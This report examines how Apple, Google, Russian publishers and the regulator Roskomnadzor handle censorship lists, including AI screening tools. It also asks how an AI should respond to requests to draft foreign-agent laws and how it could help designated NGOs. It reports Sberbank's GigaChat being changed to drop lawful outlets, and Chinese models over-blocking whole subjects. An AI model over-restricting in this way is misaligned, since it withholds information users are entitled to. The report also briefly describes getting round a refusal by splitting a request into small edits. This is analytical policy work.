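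Apple defended its app removals in 2024 as a way to keep the store available. Losing the store would harm iPhone owners, who rely on it for new apps and security updates. But the removed apps include some that people need in order to read banned news, so the store is less useful to them.

Google's experience also casts some doubt on Apple's prediction. Google refused most orders against apps, yet the Play Store was still available in June 2026, and Peskov's advice to switch to Android would make it awkward to block. YouTube, however, has been slow in Russia since the summer of 2024, and a Russian lawmaker initially described the slowdown as pressure to comply. In March 2026 Vedomosti's *Мосгорсуд подтвердил законность ограничения доступа к YouTube* (2026) reported that a Moscow court had upheld the restriction. YouTube's daily audience in Russia still grew by 4 per cent between January and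 May 2026, to 22.4 million people, according to CNews' *Аудитория YouTube в России продолжает расти, несмотря на «замедления»* (2026).

The growth in Apple's removals may have come mainly from Russia's campaign against VPNs. Critics often say that giving in invites more demands, and the growth fits that claim, but Google refused most of the orders against apps and also received hundreds more.

The criticism that compliance lends credibility to the state's lists seems stronger. Apple's notices repeat phrases such as "undesirable organisation" and "illegal in Russia" without mentioning that the European Court has condemned the vague Russian rules on blocking websites. A reader could easily take these phrases for Apple's own judgement. Apple could obey the order and still tell users who demanded the removal and under which law.

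### The choices between compliance and exit

| Choice | Example | Could an AI service that obeys Russian law take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out orders in Russia only | Apple | Yes |
| Carry out orders and tell those affected | Apple's letters to developers | Yes, unless the law forbids telling them |
| Suspend, then restore | Mozilla | It could suspend, but not restore while the order stands |
| Refuse some orders and accept fines | Google Play | No |
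| Challenge orders in court | Google | Its developer could, but would normally have to comply in the meantime |
| Withdraw a service | Google's advertising in Russia | Yes |

An AI service that obeys only Russian law can comply or leave. Google and Mozilla preserved the most access by staying and refusing to comply, which Russian law forbids. Obeying the law and preserving access conflict less if "the law" includes human-rights treaties, because the European Court found that Russia had violated Google's rights by punishing it for refusing. A developer relying on that argument would still need to keep its staff and money out of Russia's reach. If its service had more than 500,000 daily users in Russia, having no office there would break the 2021 law.

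Companies that comply fully still have some choice in how they do it. Apple and Google mostly acted when the regulator named a particular app, video or address, and did not search their services for anything Russian law might prohibit. An AI that read the statutes and applied them to every answer would therefore be stricter than Apple. Its developer could instead choose to act only on written orders that name specific material, check that each order comes from a body with the power to issue it, and publish how many answers it withheld as a result.

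The developer would also have to decide where to put the restriction. Apple can remove an app from one country's store and leave it in the others. A filter on the Russian version of an AI service would work similarly, and the developer could switch it off if the law changed. But if the developer trained the model to avoid OVD-Info or RFE/RL, the restriction would also affect users outside Russia, such as a Russian journalist in Berlin.

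## Automated screening against state lists, and duties placed on AI makers in Russia

Apple and Google mostly act only after the Russian regulator names a particular app or video. Russian editors have to find listed names themselves, in texts that may mention hundreds of people, and some now use software to do it. The state is also building its own systems to search and filter the internet. In June 2026 a deputy justice minister proposed holding the owners of AI services responsible for what those services produce.

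### Matching names

In August 2026 South Ural State University presented a service that checks documents against five state lists. They cover foreign agents, undesirable organisations, extremist organisations, extremist materials, and people and groups that Russia's financial-monitoring agency links to extremism or terrorism. The service extracts the names from an uploaded file, compares them with the lists and reports each match with the surrounding text, according to SecurityLab's *«Врагов народа» теперь можно искать автоматически* (2026). It downloads new data at 3 a.m. every day. Vladimir Surin, who teaches at the university, says that the service does not declare anyone a foreign agent and that a person must check each match against the official source. The university has not published an error rate or explained how the service handles people who share a name.

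Rukontekst, a Russian plagiarism-detection company, has described a similar check for academic work in more detail. Its four lists hold more than 25,000 entries, which it expands into over 845,000 search forms because Russian names change their endings with grammatical case and also appear as initials, pseudonyms and Latin spellings. The software highlights each match and shows whether the required label accompanies it. In CNews' *«Руконтекст» автоматизировал поиск упоминаний иноагентов в научных работах* (2026), the company's director says that a match either exists or does not, but concedes that even an exact surname match cannot establish that the text means the listed person. An author or editor therefore marks each match as "confirmed", "other person" or "false alarm".

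### Judging what a text says

Russian publishers must also look for "LGBT propaganda", extremism and, since 1 March 2026, "propaganda" of drugs. They can't find this material by checking a list of names, so the software for it classifies text. A monitoring service from a Moscow technical university, for example, first searches for words from a dictionary, reducing each word to its base form to catch all its endings. A neural network then assesses the passage, according to RIA Novosti's *Российские ученые создали сервис для распознавания фейков в интернете* (2026).

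Eksmo, part of Russia's largest publishing group, says it uses some of the most expensive models available, trained on current laws and court practice. Mail.ru's *В «Эксмо» рассказали об «огромных» тратах на поиск запрещенного контента* reports how Eksmo's director, Evgeny Kapyev, described the process. The system splits a book into fragments, marks passages that may involve extremism, drugs or sexual content, discards obvious false alarms and classifies what remains. It would reproduce the leanings of the courts it learned from, as would a law-following AI that predicts court rulings.

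In April 2026 Eksmo reported more than 45,000 AI checks, 5,000 internal reviews and about 530 titles sent to outside experts. It had found foreign agents and undesirable organisations in footnotes, and other possible violations in medical books, biology textbooks and art albums, according to ПРАЙМ's *Издательство "Эксмо" провело более 45 тысяч внутренних экспертиз* (2026). In July the group's head, Oleg Novikov, put the internal reviews at about 20,000 and the outside ones at 600. He said neural networks flag pages for editors and do not make the final decision, according to The Insider's *Russia’s largest publishing group Eksmo-AST fires employees*. The company has not said how often its editors overrule a flag, so it is unclear how much their review matters.

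### What Roskomnadzor is building

Roskomnadzor's staff long searched for banned material mainly by hand. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023), an investigation based on leaked documents, quotes a complaint from inside the system: "We don't have even a free finger". According to NEWS.ru's *Роскомнадзор начал искать запрещённый контент в Сети с помощью ИИ*, when the regulator began using AI for the search, it said the software could check 11.7 million texts a day with an error of no more than 15 per cent and would make its experts more than 14 times as productive. The regulator did not explain what the 15 per cent measured. If it meant the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, the software could have raised well over a million false alarms a day.

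RTVI reports that in 2023 Roskomnadzor took three hours to find illegal content after publication and wanted to reduce this to one hour by 2026. It also wanted to cut the rate of wrongly identified violations in the media from 20 to 10 per cent. RB.RU's *Роскомнадзор усилит контроль интернет-трафика с помощью ИИ* (2026) gives the current average as six hours, down from 48 in 2020, so the two sources are probably measuring different things.

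The newest system cost 2.27 billion roubles (about 27 million dollars). Roskomnadzor planned it for 2026, and by mid-November had built it into the equipment that filters traffic on Russian networks, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). It may have little to do with texts, since the regulator's programme document says it contains no large language model. Two outside experts have inferred different purposes for it. Dmitry Kuteinikov of RKS Global thinks it estimates whether someone is using a VPN from the size and rhythm of data packets, the length of a session and the server's host. Leonid Konik, a telecoms analyst, thinks the regulator mainly wants to find copies of blocked sites by comparing their content.

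If Kuteinikov is right, the filter will mainly affect people trying to reach banned outlets. It could also block company networks by mistake. In Mediasat's *Российские власти начали фильтровать интернет-трафик с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he warns that it is almost impossible to find the cause of such an error and get it corrected, because Roskomnadzor acts without going to court or giving notice and does not publish its criteria.

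A contractor in Kazan worked on an AI assistant for the FSB that would have combined media monitoring with closed databases. More than 550 of the nearly 5,000 items in the FSB briefings used to train and test it came from independent outlets. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that the contractor stopped work in autumn 2025 without delivering a system. The contractor had planned to use Llama 2, which its American developer, Meta, lets people download. A developer can refuse to supply a security service, but it can do little to stop the service from using a model it has already released.

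### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical tool screens 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) mention someone on a list. It correctly flags 95 per cent of these, or 950, and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,000, or 4,950. An editor therefore receives 5,900 flags, of which only about 16 per cent are right. Most of the flags are wrong because texts that mention no one on the list outnumber the others by 99 to one, so even a low error rate among them produces many false flags.

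The share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of texts that contain a listed name, *s* is the share of those texts that the tool flags, and *f* is the share of texts without a listed name that it flags. The table keeps *s* at 95 per cent and varies *p* and *f*.

| Texts with a listed name | Harmless texts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
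|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| 30% | 5% | 28,500 | 3,500 | 89% |

The last row uses the same tool as the first. If Roskomnadzor's target means that nine out of ten flags should be right, the agency could come close without improving its software by using it on outlets where it expects many violations. The better figure would then reflect which outlets officials chose to watch.

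Software that only compares names could plausibly have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Suppose that each name in a text has a one in a thousand chance of belonging to a namesake of someone on a list. A text with 50 names then has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one false match, and a dissertation that cites 500 people has a chance of almost 40 per cent. Full names and dates of birth would reduce false matches, but footnotes usually give only a surname and initials.

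Reviewing the 5,900 flags at five minutes each would take one person about 12 weeks. All these developers offer human review as a safeguard, but it takes far more work than the screening. RTVI cites Igor Bederov, an investigator at the security company T.Hunter, who thought that even after two years at least 60 per cent of the content that Roskomnadzor's AI found would probably still need a human check. A target of detecting violations within an hour leaves little time for that check if officials also want to block the material quickly.

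### From a flag to a removal

An editor who studies a flagged passage may still be unsure whether it breaks the law. Under the drug-propaganda law, a company can be fined up to 600,000 roubles for distributing a work without the required warning, and a repeat offence can mean up to two years in prison, according to Kommersant's *Глава «Эксмо-АСТ» рассказал о десяти критериях проверки книг перед публикацией* (2026). Suppose an old title earns its publisher 20,000 roubles a year and the editor is 95 per cent sure it is lawful. If officials were certain to check it, the expected fine at the maximum rate would be 30,000 roubles, so withdrawing the book would be cheaper. Officials check only some books, which lowers the expected fine, but the risk of prison could easily outweigh that reduction.

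Publishers and sellers have behaved much as this calculation suggests. Before the law took effect, the e-book platform LitRes withdrew about 4,500 titles as a precaution. Its director said many of them did not directly break the law, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. The literary critic Galina Yuzefovich (2026) describes in *Kremlin’s Wartime Censorship Could Prove Fatal for Russia’s Beleaguered Book Industry* how publishers initially stopped selling a broad range of books while they checked their catalogues. AI sped up the search but flagged so many references that human checks became a bottleneck. The affected books included those by Denis Dragunsky, whose name the software apparently linked to the word "drug".

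This evidence concerns drugs, where the offence depends on a vague distinction between a mention that serves the plot and "propaganda". A missing foreign-agent label is easier to correct, because the editor can add it. But an editor who labels a namesake wrongly tells readers that a scholar is a foreign agent, and one who is unsure may prefer to delete the footnote. Links to undesirable organisations are riskier still. Yuzefovich reports that the European University at St Petersburg was fined because its library held monographs from the 1990s supported by American foundations that are now listed as undesirable.

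Eksmo has particular reason to be afraid. In April 2026 investigators took Kapyev and three other employees for questioning in a criminal case over books with LGBT themes from a publisher that Eksmo had acquired. Two people in the case have received four-year suspended sentences. Novikov said the group tightened its rules after the case. Editors in such a company have reason to follow the software, since overruling it is a personal risk and following it leaves a record that explains their decision.

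### GigaChat's recommendations

In August 2025, a pro-war blogger asked GigaChat, a chatbot from the state-owned bank Sberbank, for "objective, independent" media in Russian. Its answer included outlets that the authorities had designated as foreign agents or banned as undesirable. Meduza's *'Commitment to providing facts without bias'* reports that GigaChat praised Meduza itself for its analytical approach. Journalists from The Bell entered a similar prompt and got Proekt, which has both designations, and Mediazona, a designated foreign agent. When a journalist from RT asked for bloggers to follow, the list included Alexei Navalny.

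The next day The Bell found that GigaChat had stopped recommending these outlets and was suggesting the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti instead, though it no longer called them independent. Sberbank's developers appear to have changed the chatbot after the press reports.

The new answers avoided more than the foreign-agent law required. GigaChat could lawfully have mentioned Mediazona with a label, but promoting an undesirable organisation such as Proekt could be an offence. A careful AI that follows the law would have dropped Proekt, kept Mediazona with a label, and told the user that it had left out banned outlets. Sberbank had little reason to draw this distinction, since it lost nothing by leaving out Mediazona.

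### The Justice Ministry's proposal

On 25 June 2026 Oleg Sviridenko, a deputy justice minister, told a legal forum in St Petersburg that the more than 500 foreign agents living abroad did less harm than they would in Russia. He then asked the audience to imagine AI replacing them and doing everything they had done. He said owners of AI platforms should install filters "designed, at least, for national security", and mentioned Yandex and Sberbank's GigaChat. He wanted the law to define who would be responsible, "as in China", and suggested administrative, possibly criminal and above all financial penalties. Kommersant's *В Минюсте предложили ввести уголовную ответственность для владельцев ИИ-площадок* (2026) also quotes him as saying he might be raising the matter too early.

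Sviridenko pointed out that Russia can collect little from Google, while Russian companies can pay. His proposal would therefore most affect companies with staff and money in Russia. Three days earlier, Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) described a draft AI law that would let businesses choose their technology and let foreign systems already in sensitive use continue until 2032 if their data stayed in Russia. Russian users could still have reached a foreign model whose maker was as hard to fine as Google.

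Radio Svoboda's *Замглавы Минюста: искусственный интеллект может заменить "иноагентов"* (2026) notes that Sviridenko did not explain whether the filters should look for texts written in a foreign agent's name, texts in the same style, or something else. A developer can check an answer for names on the register, but it can only check whether an answer does what a foreign agent would have done by judging the opinions in it. The Justice Ministry's usual accusation of spreading "unreliable information" about government decisions covers many opinions. Yandex or Sberbank would probably over-comply, like the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested, and block whole subjects.

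Russian officials have consistently said that a person must answer for what software does. The day before Sviridenko spoke, another deputy justice minister said that AI cannot commit a crime because it has no consciousness or will (RIA Novosti, *ИИ не может быть субъектом преступления, заявил замглавы Минюста*, 2026). In November a department head at the ministry said that officials are responsible for decisions they make with AI (RAPSI, *Чиновники отвечают за принятые с помощью ИИ решения*, 2026). The rule is sensible in itself, but under a repressive law it gives the responsible person one more reason to accept the software's flag.

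### A legality-following AI as the screener

An AI that follows the law would check a manuscript better than a frightened publisher, and could protect an editor from both fines and needless cuts. It would tell her which list a name was on and what that status required, ask for a date of birth before treating a namesake as a match, and point out where the law requires a label but not deletion.

The strongest argument for such tools is that people face the fines whether or not they use software. Yuzefovich thinks a bookshop cannot avoid every foreign agent, since translators and illustrators count too. Even the inaccurate tool in the worked example would help a small journal. Only 50 of the 94,100 texts it did not flag, about one in 1,900, would mention someone on a list, so the editor could publish the unflagged texts with little worry.

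How much automated screening protects publishers depends on whether officials accept an honest check as a defence. In September 2025 a Digital Development Ministry official announced an AI tool, made with Roskomnadzor, that publishers could use to look for drug propaganda before consulting an editor. Meduza's *Russian authorities create AI tool to censor books for ‘drug propaganda’* mentions no promise that a publisher whose book passed the check would be safe from a fine. Such a promise would do more to stop precautionary removals than a more accurate model would.

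A law-following AI working for Roskomnadzor would report every missing label it found, including those that officials now overlook for lack of time. Konik told Forbes that machine learning could also find people who had copied or quoted banned content. Perfect name matching would leave these people worse off, because the tool would miss fewer of them.

Officials sometimes hesitate to enforce a ban. In April 2026 a Moscow court banned content on the humour site YaPlakal, but Roskomnadzor did not add the site to its register because the ruling had not identified the prohibited material, according to Meduza's *Russia’s internet regulator declines to block ‘YaPlakal’ site* (2026). An AI that follows the law could have raised the same objection, because the order itself was defective.

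Novikov said that several Eksmo-AST employees had resigned, and that the group had dismissed others who were not ready, or did not want, to meet the law's requirements. An AI that follows the law could not have refused as they did, because they had no legal defect to point to. Nobody has published how many there were, and the checks continued without them, so their refusal may have saved few books. But a publisher that automates the checks needs fewer people who are willing to do them. Developers could preserve some of that resistance by declining to sell screening tools to the regulator, or by building tools that never remove a text themselves and that record how often their flags were wrong.

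## Requests to an AI to draft bills on NGOs and the media

A developer that declines to sell screening tools to Russia's regulator may still offer a chatbot that can draft the laws those tools help enforce. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow the legal rules that would apply to a human in its place, and hardly any country punishes a parliamentary clerk for drafting an unconstitutional bill. An AI that checked only whether a request was lawful would therefore draft a ban on foreign grants as readily as a routine bill.

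### How lawmakers use AI

The first enacted law known to have been written by a chatbot was an ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The city council passed it unanimously in October 2023. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had ChatGPT write it and told his colleagues only afterwards. According to Fox News, he said the proposal would not even have reached a vote if he had told them earlier.

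The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan in April 2025. AI would help write new laws and revise old ones, and a new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, would oversee the work, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a law firm's note. The government promised to issue legislation up to 70 per cent faster. *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, gives a reason to doubt this: reaching agreement usually takes longer than writing the text, even among the few people who rule a monarchy.

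Elsewhere AI mostly assists with parts of the work. Italy's Senate uses it to group similar amendments, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested it on explanatory notes, according to Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026). The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* cites an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature. European Parliament staff have received AI-written amendments citing laws that do not exist, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*.

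No government is publicly known to have used AI to write a restriction on NGOs or the media. That is only weak evidence that none has, because lawmakers often keep quiet about using AI. A staffer in the US House of Representatives called the subject taboo, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, found no regulations limiting the use of AI to write laws.

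The nearest known case is a bill on children's online safety that Kazakhstan's parliament drafted with AI-Quryltai, a platform that includes a legal model built on more than 800,000 legal acts. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*, the bill contains over 120 amendments and would require platforms to label and verify apps, games and other digital products, and to block them if "threats or violations" came to light. Qazinform, the state news agency, does not explain what counts as a threat, and a loose definition could cover news apps. Deputies say they reviewed every proposal, and the bill has gone to the government for comment.

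### One conversation in three stages

Suppose an aide to a member of parliament asks an AI assistant for a bill on foreign influence, then returns twice to change it.

| What the aide asks for | Who must register | What triggers the duty | Who decides | What the AI might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A register of foreign governments' lobbyists | People whom a foreign government pays to lobby | An agreement to lobby | The person registers, and a court settles disputes | Draft it |
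| A 20 per cent threshold | Every NGO above it | Foreign income of any kind | The NGO registers, and a ministry can fine it | Warn, offer a narrower text, perhaps draft with safeguards |
| "Anyone under foreign influence" | Anyone | Whatever the ministry counts as influence | The ministry, with no court review | Decline and explain why |

The AI should treat the first request as ordinary work and do it well. Its main clause might read, "A person who agrees, at the direction of a foreign government, to influence a public decision must register the agreement within 28 days." The word "direction" leaves out people who merely receive money, and avoids the trouble that "request" has caused in FARA. "Foreign government" leaves out private foundations. The 28 days run from the agreement, which has a definite date. A good drafter would also ask the aide whether to exempt journalists and lawyers,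 and who would run the register.

A week later the aide says that the party wants to register every NGO that gets at least 20 per cent of its income from abroad. In the bill's text, this changes one definition and adds a number, but it removes lobbying from the test. As under Georgia's 2024 law, a shelter with enough foreign funding would have to register, while a consultancy lobbying for a foreign government would not unless the bill also kept the old clause.

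The AI should say this before it writes anything, and ask what problem existing law fails to solve. When Uganda's government introduced its sovereignty bill, civil society leader Sarah Bireete asked why it didn't just amend the law on NGOs, according to AP's *‘Sovereignty’ bill seeking to deter foreign influence has drawn widespread concern* (2026). If the aide's party wants to know who pays for lobbying, the AI could suggest a register of all paid lobbyists instead. In an EU country, the AI should add that the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's similar law in 2020.

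If the aide still wants the threshold, reasonable people could disagree about what the AI should do. It could draft a clause that carries no label, exempts small groups, and requires a court to approve any penalty. That seems defensible where courts are independent and groups can raise money at home. Where neither is true, the safeguards would have little effect in practice, and the AI would do better to offer only the lobbying register.

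Safeguards can also protect a bad law from challenge. Slovakia's parliament considered three versions of a bill on NGOs within a year, and Verfassungsblog's *The NGO's Guide to Authoritarianism* (2025) argues that each was harder to challenge in court than the last because the government learned from its critics' legal analyses. The first, in April 2024, would have labelled groups that received more than 5,000 euros a year from abroad. Amnesty International's *Slovakia* (2024) called it a "near carbon copy" of Hungary's law. The second would have required NGOs, but not consultancies or law firms, to register as lobbyists if they tried to persuade elected officials, and would have let the ministry dissolve some associations without going to court. The final version dropped the lobbying rules but kept duties to publish donors, income and spending, backed by fines.

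An AI asked to fix the weaknesses in such a bill could do in minutes what took the Slovak government months. But the critics' analyses also seem to have helped remove the label and the lobbying duties, so some of the fixes reduced the burden on NGOs. The AI can distinguish these from changes that mainly make the law easier to defend by asking whether a change reduces what officials may do. Exempting small groups does, but replacing an insulting label with a neutral one while keeping every duty does not.

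In the third request, the aide wants the bill to cover "anyone under foreign influence", with the ministry deciding who that is and no appeal to a court. This goes further than Russia's present law, which lets people sue after they are designated. People could not tell from the bill's text whether it applied to them or get a mistake corrected. The first draft of Uganda's bill had similar faults. According to Human Rights Watch, its definition of "promoting" a foreigner's interests included activities "related to the implementation of Government policy", and the ministry could inspect an agent's premises without a court order.

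The AI should decline to write this version, give the reason in a sentence or two, and offer to return to the first one. It can still explain how existing laws of this kind work and what courts have said about them.

An aide who wanted the third bill could ask for it through a series of small edits. He could delete "at the direction of", change "foreign government" to "foreign source" a few messages later, and finally ask the AI to tidy up by removing the chapter on appeals. Each edit looks minor, so the AI has to reread the whole bill after every change. Rereading doesn't help if the aide starts a new conversation for each clause, because the AI never sees the whole bill. On its own, a request to exclude court review could belong to many ordinary bills, so the best the AI can do is ask which decisions the clause would cover.

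### Arguments for writing the bill anyway

Legislators vote on a bill and voters can remove them, so an AI that withholds a text from an elected member partly replaces a parliament's judgement with a company's. This argument is convincing when members and the public have time to read the bill. In Slovakia, a member submitted the second version two hours before a committee meeting. He said he had worked on it with the prime minister's office. Because it came from a member, it avoided the public consultation and the check against EU law that a government bill needs. Hungary's 2017 law was also introduced as a members' bill. bne IntelliNews' *Czech ruling coalition drafts Russian-style NGO bill* reports that an aide to the prime minister helped to draft the Czech text, which one of its backers also wanted to introduce as a members' bill. An AI that defers to parliament could offer to write consultation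 questions and an impact assessment along with the bill.

Someone who asks an AI to draft such a bill may not want it to become law. An opposition member may want to prepare for a bill the government is likely to introduce, and a law teacher may need a flawed one for an exam. Refusing them would hinder the scrutiny the AI was trying to protect. But an outline with comments is enough for most of this work, and real examples are public. A complete bill with penalties, starting dates and amendments to other acts is useful mainly to someone who intends to introduce it.

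Governments that want such laws have their own lawyers or can copy another country's text, as Kyrgyzstan did. An AI's refusal to draft them would not have stopped any of the laws in force today. A refusal could matter more to a small party without legal staff, or to a minister whose own lawyers object. Writing the phrase "anyone under foreign influence" takes no skill, but making it work requires skilled changes to the tax code, banking rules and criminal procedure so that they fit together. An AI would save the most labour on those changes.

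### Speed, copying and skilled vagueness

Experience in the US House suggests that AI does not yet speed up careful drafting, though critics worry that it will let governments pass repressive laws faster. An adviser to the office that checks House bills told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI drafts than they would writing from scratch, The Next Web reports. Politico found no bill voted on in either chamber of Congress that was entirely AI-written.

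The faults those lawyers find would do a different kind of damage in a foreign-agent law. If a law defines "state" as only the 50 states, for example, it shuts Washington DC out of a federal programme, and the government has failed to do what it wanted. But if a foreign-agent law accidentally covers too many people, the ministry loses nothing, because it can choose whom to pursue. Careless drafting is therefore a risk here as well as skilled drafting. Speed could also matter late in the process, when a government might answer a critical legal opinion with a new text the same afternoon.

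Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, propose that states restrict NGOs because of what they observe in their region, rather than because NGOs are multiplying or their own citizens are protesting. AI could spread such laws beyond a region. The legal scholar Ryan Calo told McQue that models learn from existing laws and may encourage conformity with them. An aide who asked only for "a transparency law for NGOs" might then receive Hungary's foreign-funding threshold without knowing where it came from.

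Copying existing laws can also help legislators. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, used AI to compare how other states protect the data they hold. It pointed her to a law, and after contacting the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, she based her own bill on it. An AI that names the source of each clause it borrows would let a legislator check how the original has worked.

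Skilled drafting is most dangerous when it hides whom a law targets. Schneier on Security uses the political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect, and warns that AI could produce many more of them. A foreign-agent law can use similarly obscure wording to burden chosen groups instead of exempting them. Given the financial accounts of every NGO in a country, an AI could find the foreign-funding threshold that catches the government's six most effective critics and spares its allies.

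The AI should refuse, in any country, to search for a threshold that would mostly cover the government's critics. But a responsible legislator also needs to know whom a bill would affect, and Kazakhstan's platform is supposed to identify those groups in advance. The AI can therefore report that a proposed threshold would mostly cover the government's critics, as Israel's did.

### Whose legislators get help

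An AI usually cannot verify that a user works for a parliament, and the claim should make little difference, because any user can hand the draft to someone else. The AI should pay more attention to hints about the bill's purpose, such as a request for a text that will "get past the judges before the election", than to the user's job title.

An AI should not judge users by their country. An American aide who wants registration for any nonprofit with money from a listed country, as the FRONT Act proposes, should get much the same warnings as a Georgian aide who wants a 20 per cent foreign-funding threshold. Martorell and colleagues tested AI models for national bias in requests to gain or remove power, but did not test requests for legislation. When they swapped the nationalities of the two sides, refusal rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Models were more likely to refuse requests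 of every kind that involved China or its allies, even when no power was at stake. The researchers note that these countries are also poorer and less democratic on average than America's allies, so the cause is unclear. When results were weighted by how much people use each model, requests to take power were also more likely to fail in Hindi and French than in English, but one popular model caused most of that difference.

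Developers could run a similar test on bills by sending a model the same draft with only the country's name changed. The text it offers should normally stay the same, but its warnings should depend on how much money groups can raise within the country and which courts have ruled on similar laws. If the model drafted the "foreign influence" bill for a Canadian user but refused to draft it for a Ugandan user, its decision would be based on the country instead of the bill's text.

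Even if AI systems refused consistently, most parliaments would depend on rules written by foreign companies. A government that already believes in foreign interference could easily cite an American chatbot's refusal as an example. It could also switch to a model of its own, since France and Kazakhstan have both built AI for legislative work. Both risks are reasons for an AI at the second stage to explain the problem with the threshold and offer a better text before considering a refusal, since a domestic system might draft the threshold without comment. The third request is different because no change of wording would make a law without courts or a definition acceptable.

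## AI help for organisations designated as foreign agents

An AI's refusal to draft a ban on foreign grants does not help a group already subject to one. Such a group can register and report, give up foreign money, change its legal form, go to court, move abroad or close. AI could help with all six, mainly by explaining rules and preparing documents for groups that cannot afford a lawyer. Some groups cannot find a lawyer even if they can pay. Just Security's *Distorted Laws on "Foreign Agents" Threaten Democracy* reports that El Salvador's 2025 law contributed to an exodus of human-rights defenders, journalists and lawyers.

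| Choice | What an AI can do | What needs a local lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Register and report | List duties and deadlines, fill in forms, check publications for the label | Whether the law covers the group, and whether a report would disclose protected data |
| Give up foreign money | Calculate the foreign share, budget without it, write to local donors | Whether indirect money or "influence" still counts |
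| Change legal form | Compare tax, reporting and funding rules | Whether a court would call the change evasion |
| Go to court | Put evidence in order, track time limits, draft an appeal | Strategy, and every citation in the draft |
| Move abroad | Compare registration, banking and visa rules | Staff contracts, tax, and liabilities left at home |
| Close | Plan the steps, write to staff and beneficiaries | Debts, directors' liability, and which records to keep |

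### Registering, or living without foreign money

A Russian group on the foreign-agent register has to file several kinds of report on different schedules. An AI could keep a calendar of the deadlines and revise it when the rules change. For example, the amendments of June 2026 moved more of the reporting online and let foreign agents use free form for some notices that their information has not changed, according to ICNL. Once a lawyer had checked the calendar, the group could rely on it until the next amendment.

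Before filling in a registration form, the AI should explain that registering gives the group little protection. Georgia's copy of FARA punishes even registered agents for omissions and false statements, according to CPJ's *Georgia media face fewer 'ways to survive' amid foreign funding crackdown*. Melashvili (2026) writes in *Defending Democracy in Georgia* that the March 2026 amendments bar anyone employed by an organisation with foreign income from belonging to a political party for eight years. Human Rights Watch describes the ban as covering employees of organisations that the state deems to "pursue the interests of foreign powers", which could be far fewer people. An employee who belongs to a party needs to know which reading is right, and an AI working from English summaries could not tell her.

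Giving up foreign money avoids some of these risks, but few groups can afford it. Melashvili estimates that about 90 per cent of Georgian civil society organisations received more than a fifth of their funding from abroad. Lia Chakhunashvili, who heads the Georgian Charter for Journalistic Ethics, told CPJ that her organisation would have to stop all donor-funded work before Georgia's copy of FARA took effect on 31 May 2025, and that its staff would work as volunteers for as long as they could. The news outlet OC Media, a pioneer of crowdfunding in Georgia, covers about 10 per cent of its costs through paying members. An AI drawing up a budget without foreign money would often have to tell a group that most of its services must end, and the group is better off learning this before its last grant runs out. In Russia, giving up foreign money no longer keeps a group off the register, because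 the state can list it for foreign "influence" alone.

### Companies, informal groups and accounts in Estonia

Organisations have long responded to such laws by changing their legal form. After Russia tightened its NGO rules in 2006, many re-registered as commercial bodies to avoid the paperwork, according to ICNL. When the Justice Ministry later listed the Committee against Torture as a foreign agent, the committee's head, Igor Kolyapin, announced that he would liquidate it. He had set up a new head office that would take no foreign money, and his colleagues had founded six other NGOs, according to Fox News' *Russian rights group to close over foreign agent listing*. The plan relied on the law covering only organisations with foreign funding, a requirement parliament has since dropped.

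Russia's foreign-agent law pushed other groups out of formal structures, although it was meant to bring NGOs under closer supervision. *Strategies of Environmental NGOs*, a study based on 19 interviews, describes groups that accepted only in-kind support from abroad, worked without registering, or shared resources between a registered body and an unregistered one. In December 2020, parliament responded by extending the rules to unregistered groups.

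Georgia closed such routes much faster. After the first laws passed, many NGOs registered in Estonia and moved their accounts there, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Georgia Faces OSCE Scrutiny Over Crackdown on Civil Society*. In January 2026 the speaker of parliament accused them of circumventing the law, and amendments in March extended the consent rule to such money. The amendments also covered ordinary commercial contracts, including services that embassies buy. The government later proposed to exempt these contracts, but the lawyer Nika Simonishvili calls the draft vague in JAMnews' *Lawyers on amendments to Georgia's grants law*. A news site that became a company in 2025 to escape the rules for non-profits could therefore have been subject to them again within a year.

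If an AI had correctly compared legal forms in December 2025, its advice would have been dangerous by March 2026 because the law had been amended, and the amendments also applied to earlier funding. An AI should therefore date its advice, say which bills are pending and warn the client against any arrangement that would take months to undo.

### Going to court, leaving and closing

Melashvili criticises Georgian civil society for litigating reactively instead of planning its cases. An AI could help a group prepare early by keeping a record of every official letter, the group's reply and the cost of answering it, so that a lawyer can show a court the cumulative burden. Acting before a bill passes can help even more. Just Security notes that early pressure led Georgia to withdraw its first bill and Kyrgyzstan to modify its own. AI might help at that stage by analysing a new bill quickly and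 accurately.

*The "Foreign Agent Problem"*, a law review article, recommends the dispute mechanisms of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights where domestic courts are hopeless. An AI could draft a complaint to the UN committee that oversees the treaty, but only against a state that has accepted individual complaints. India has not, so Indian groups would do better to use the High Courts, which can hear petitions about licences.

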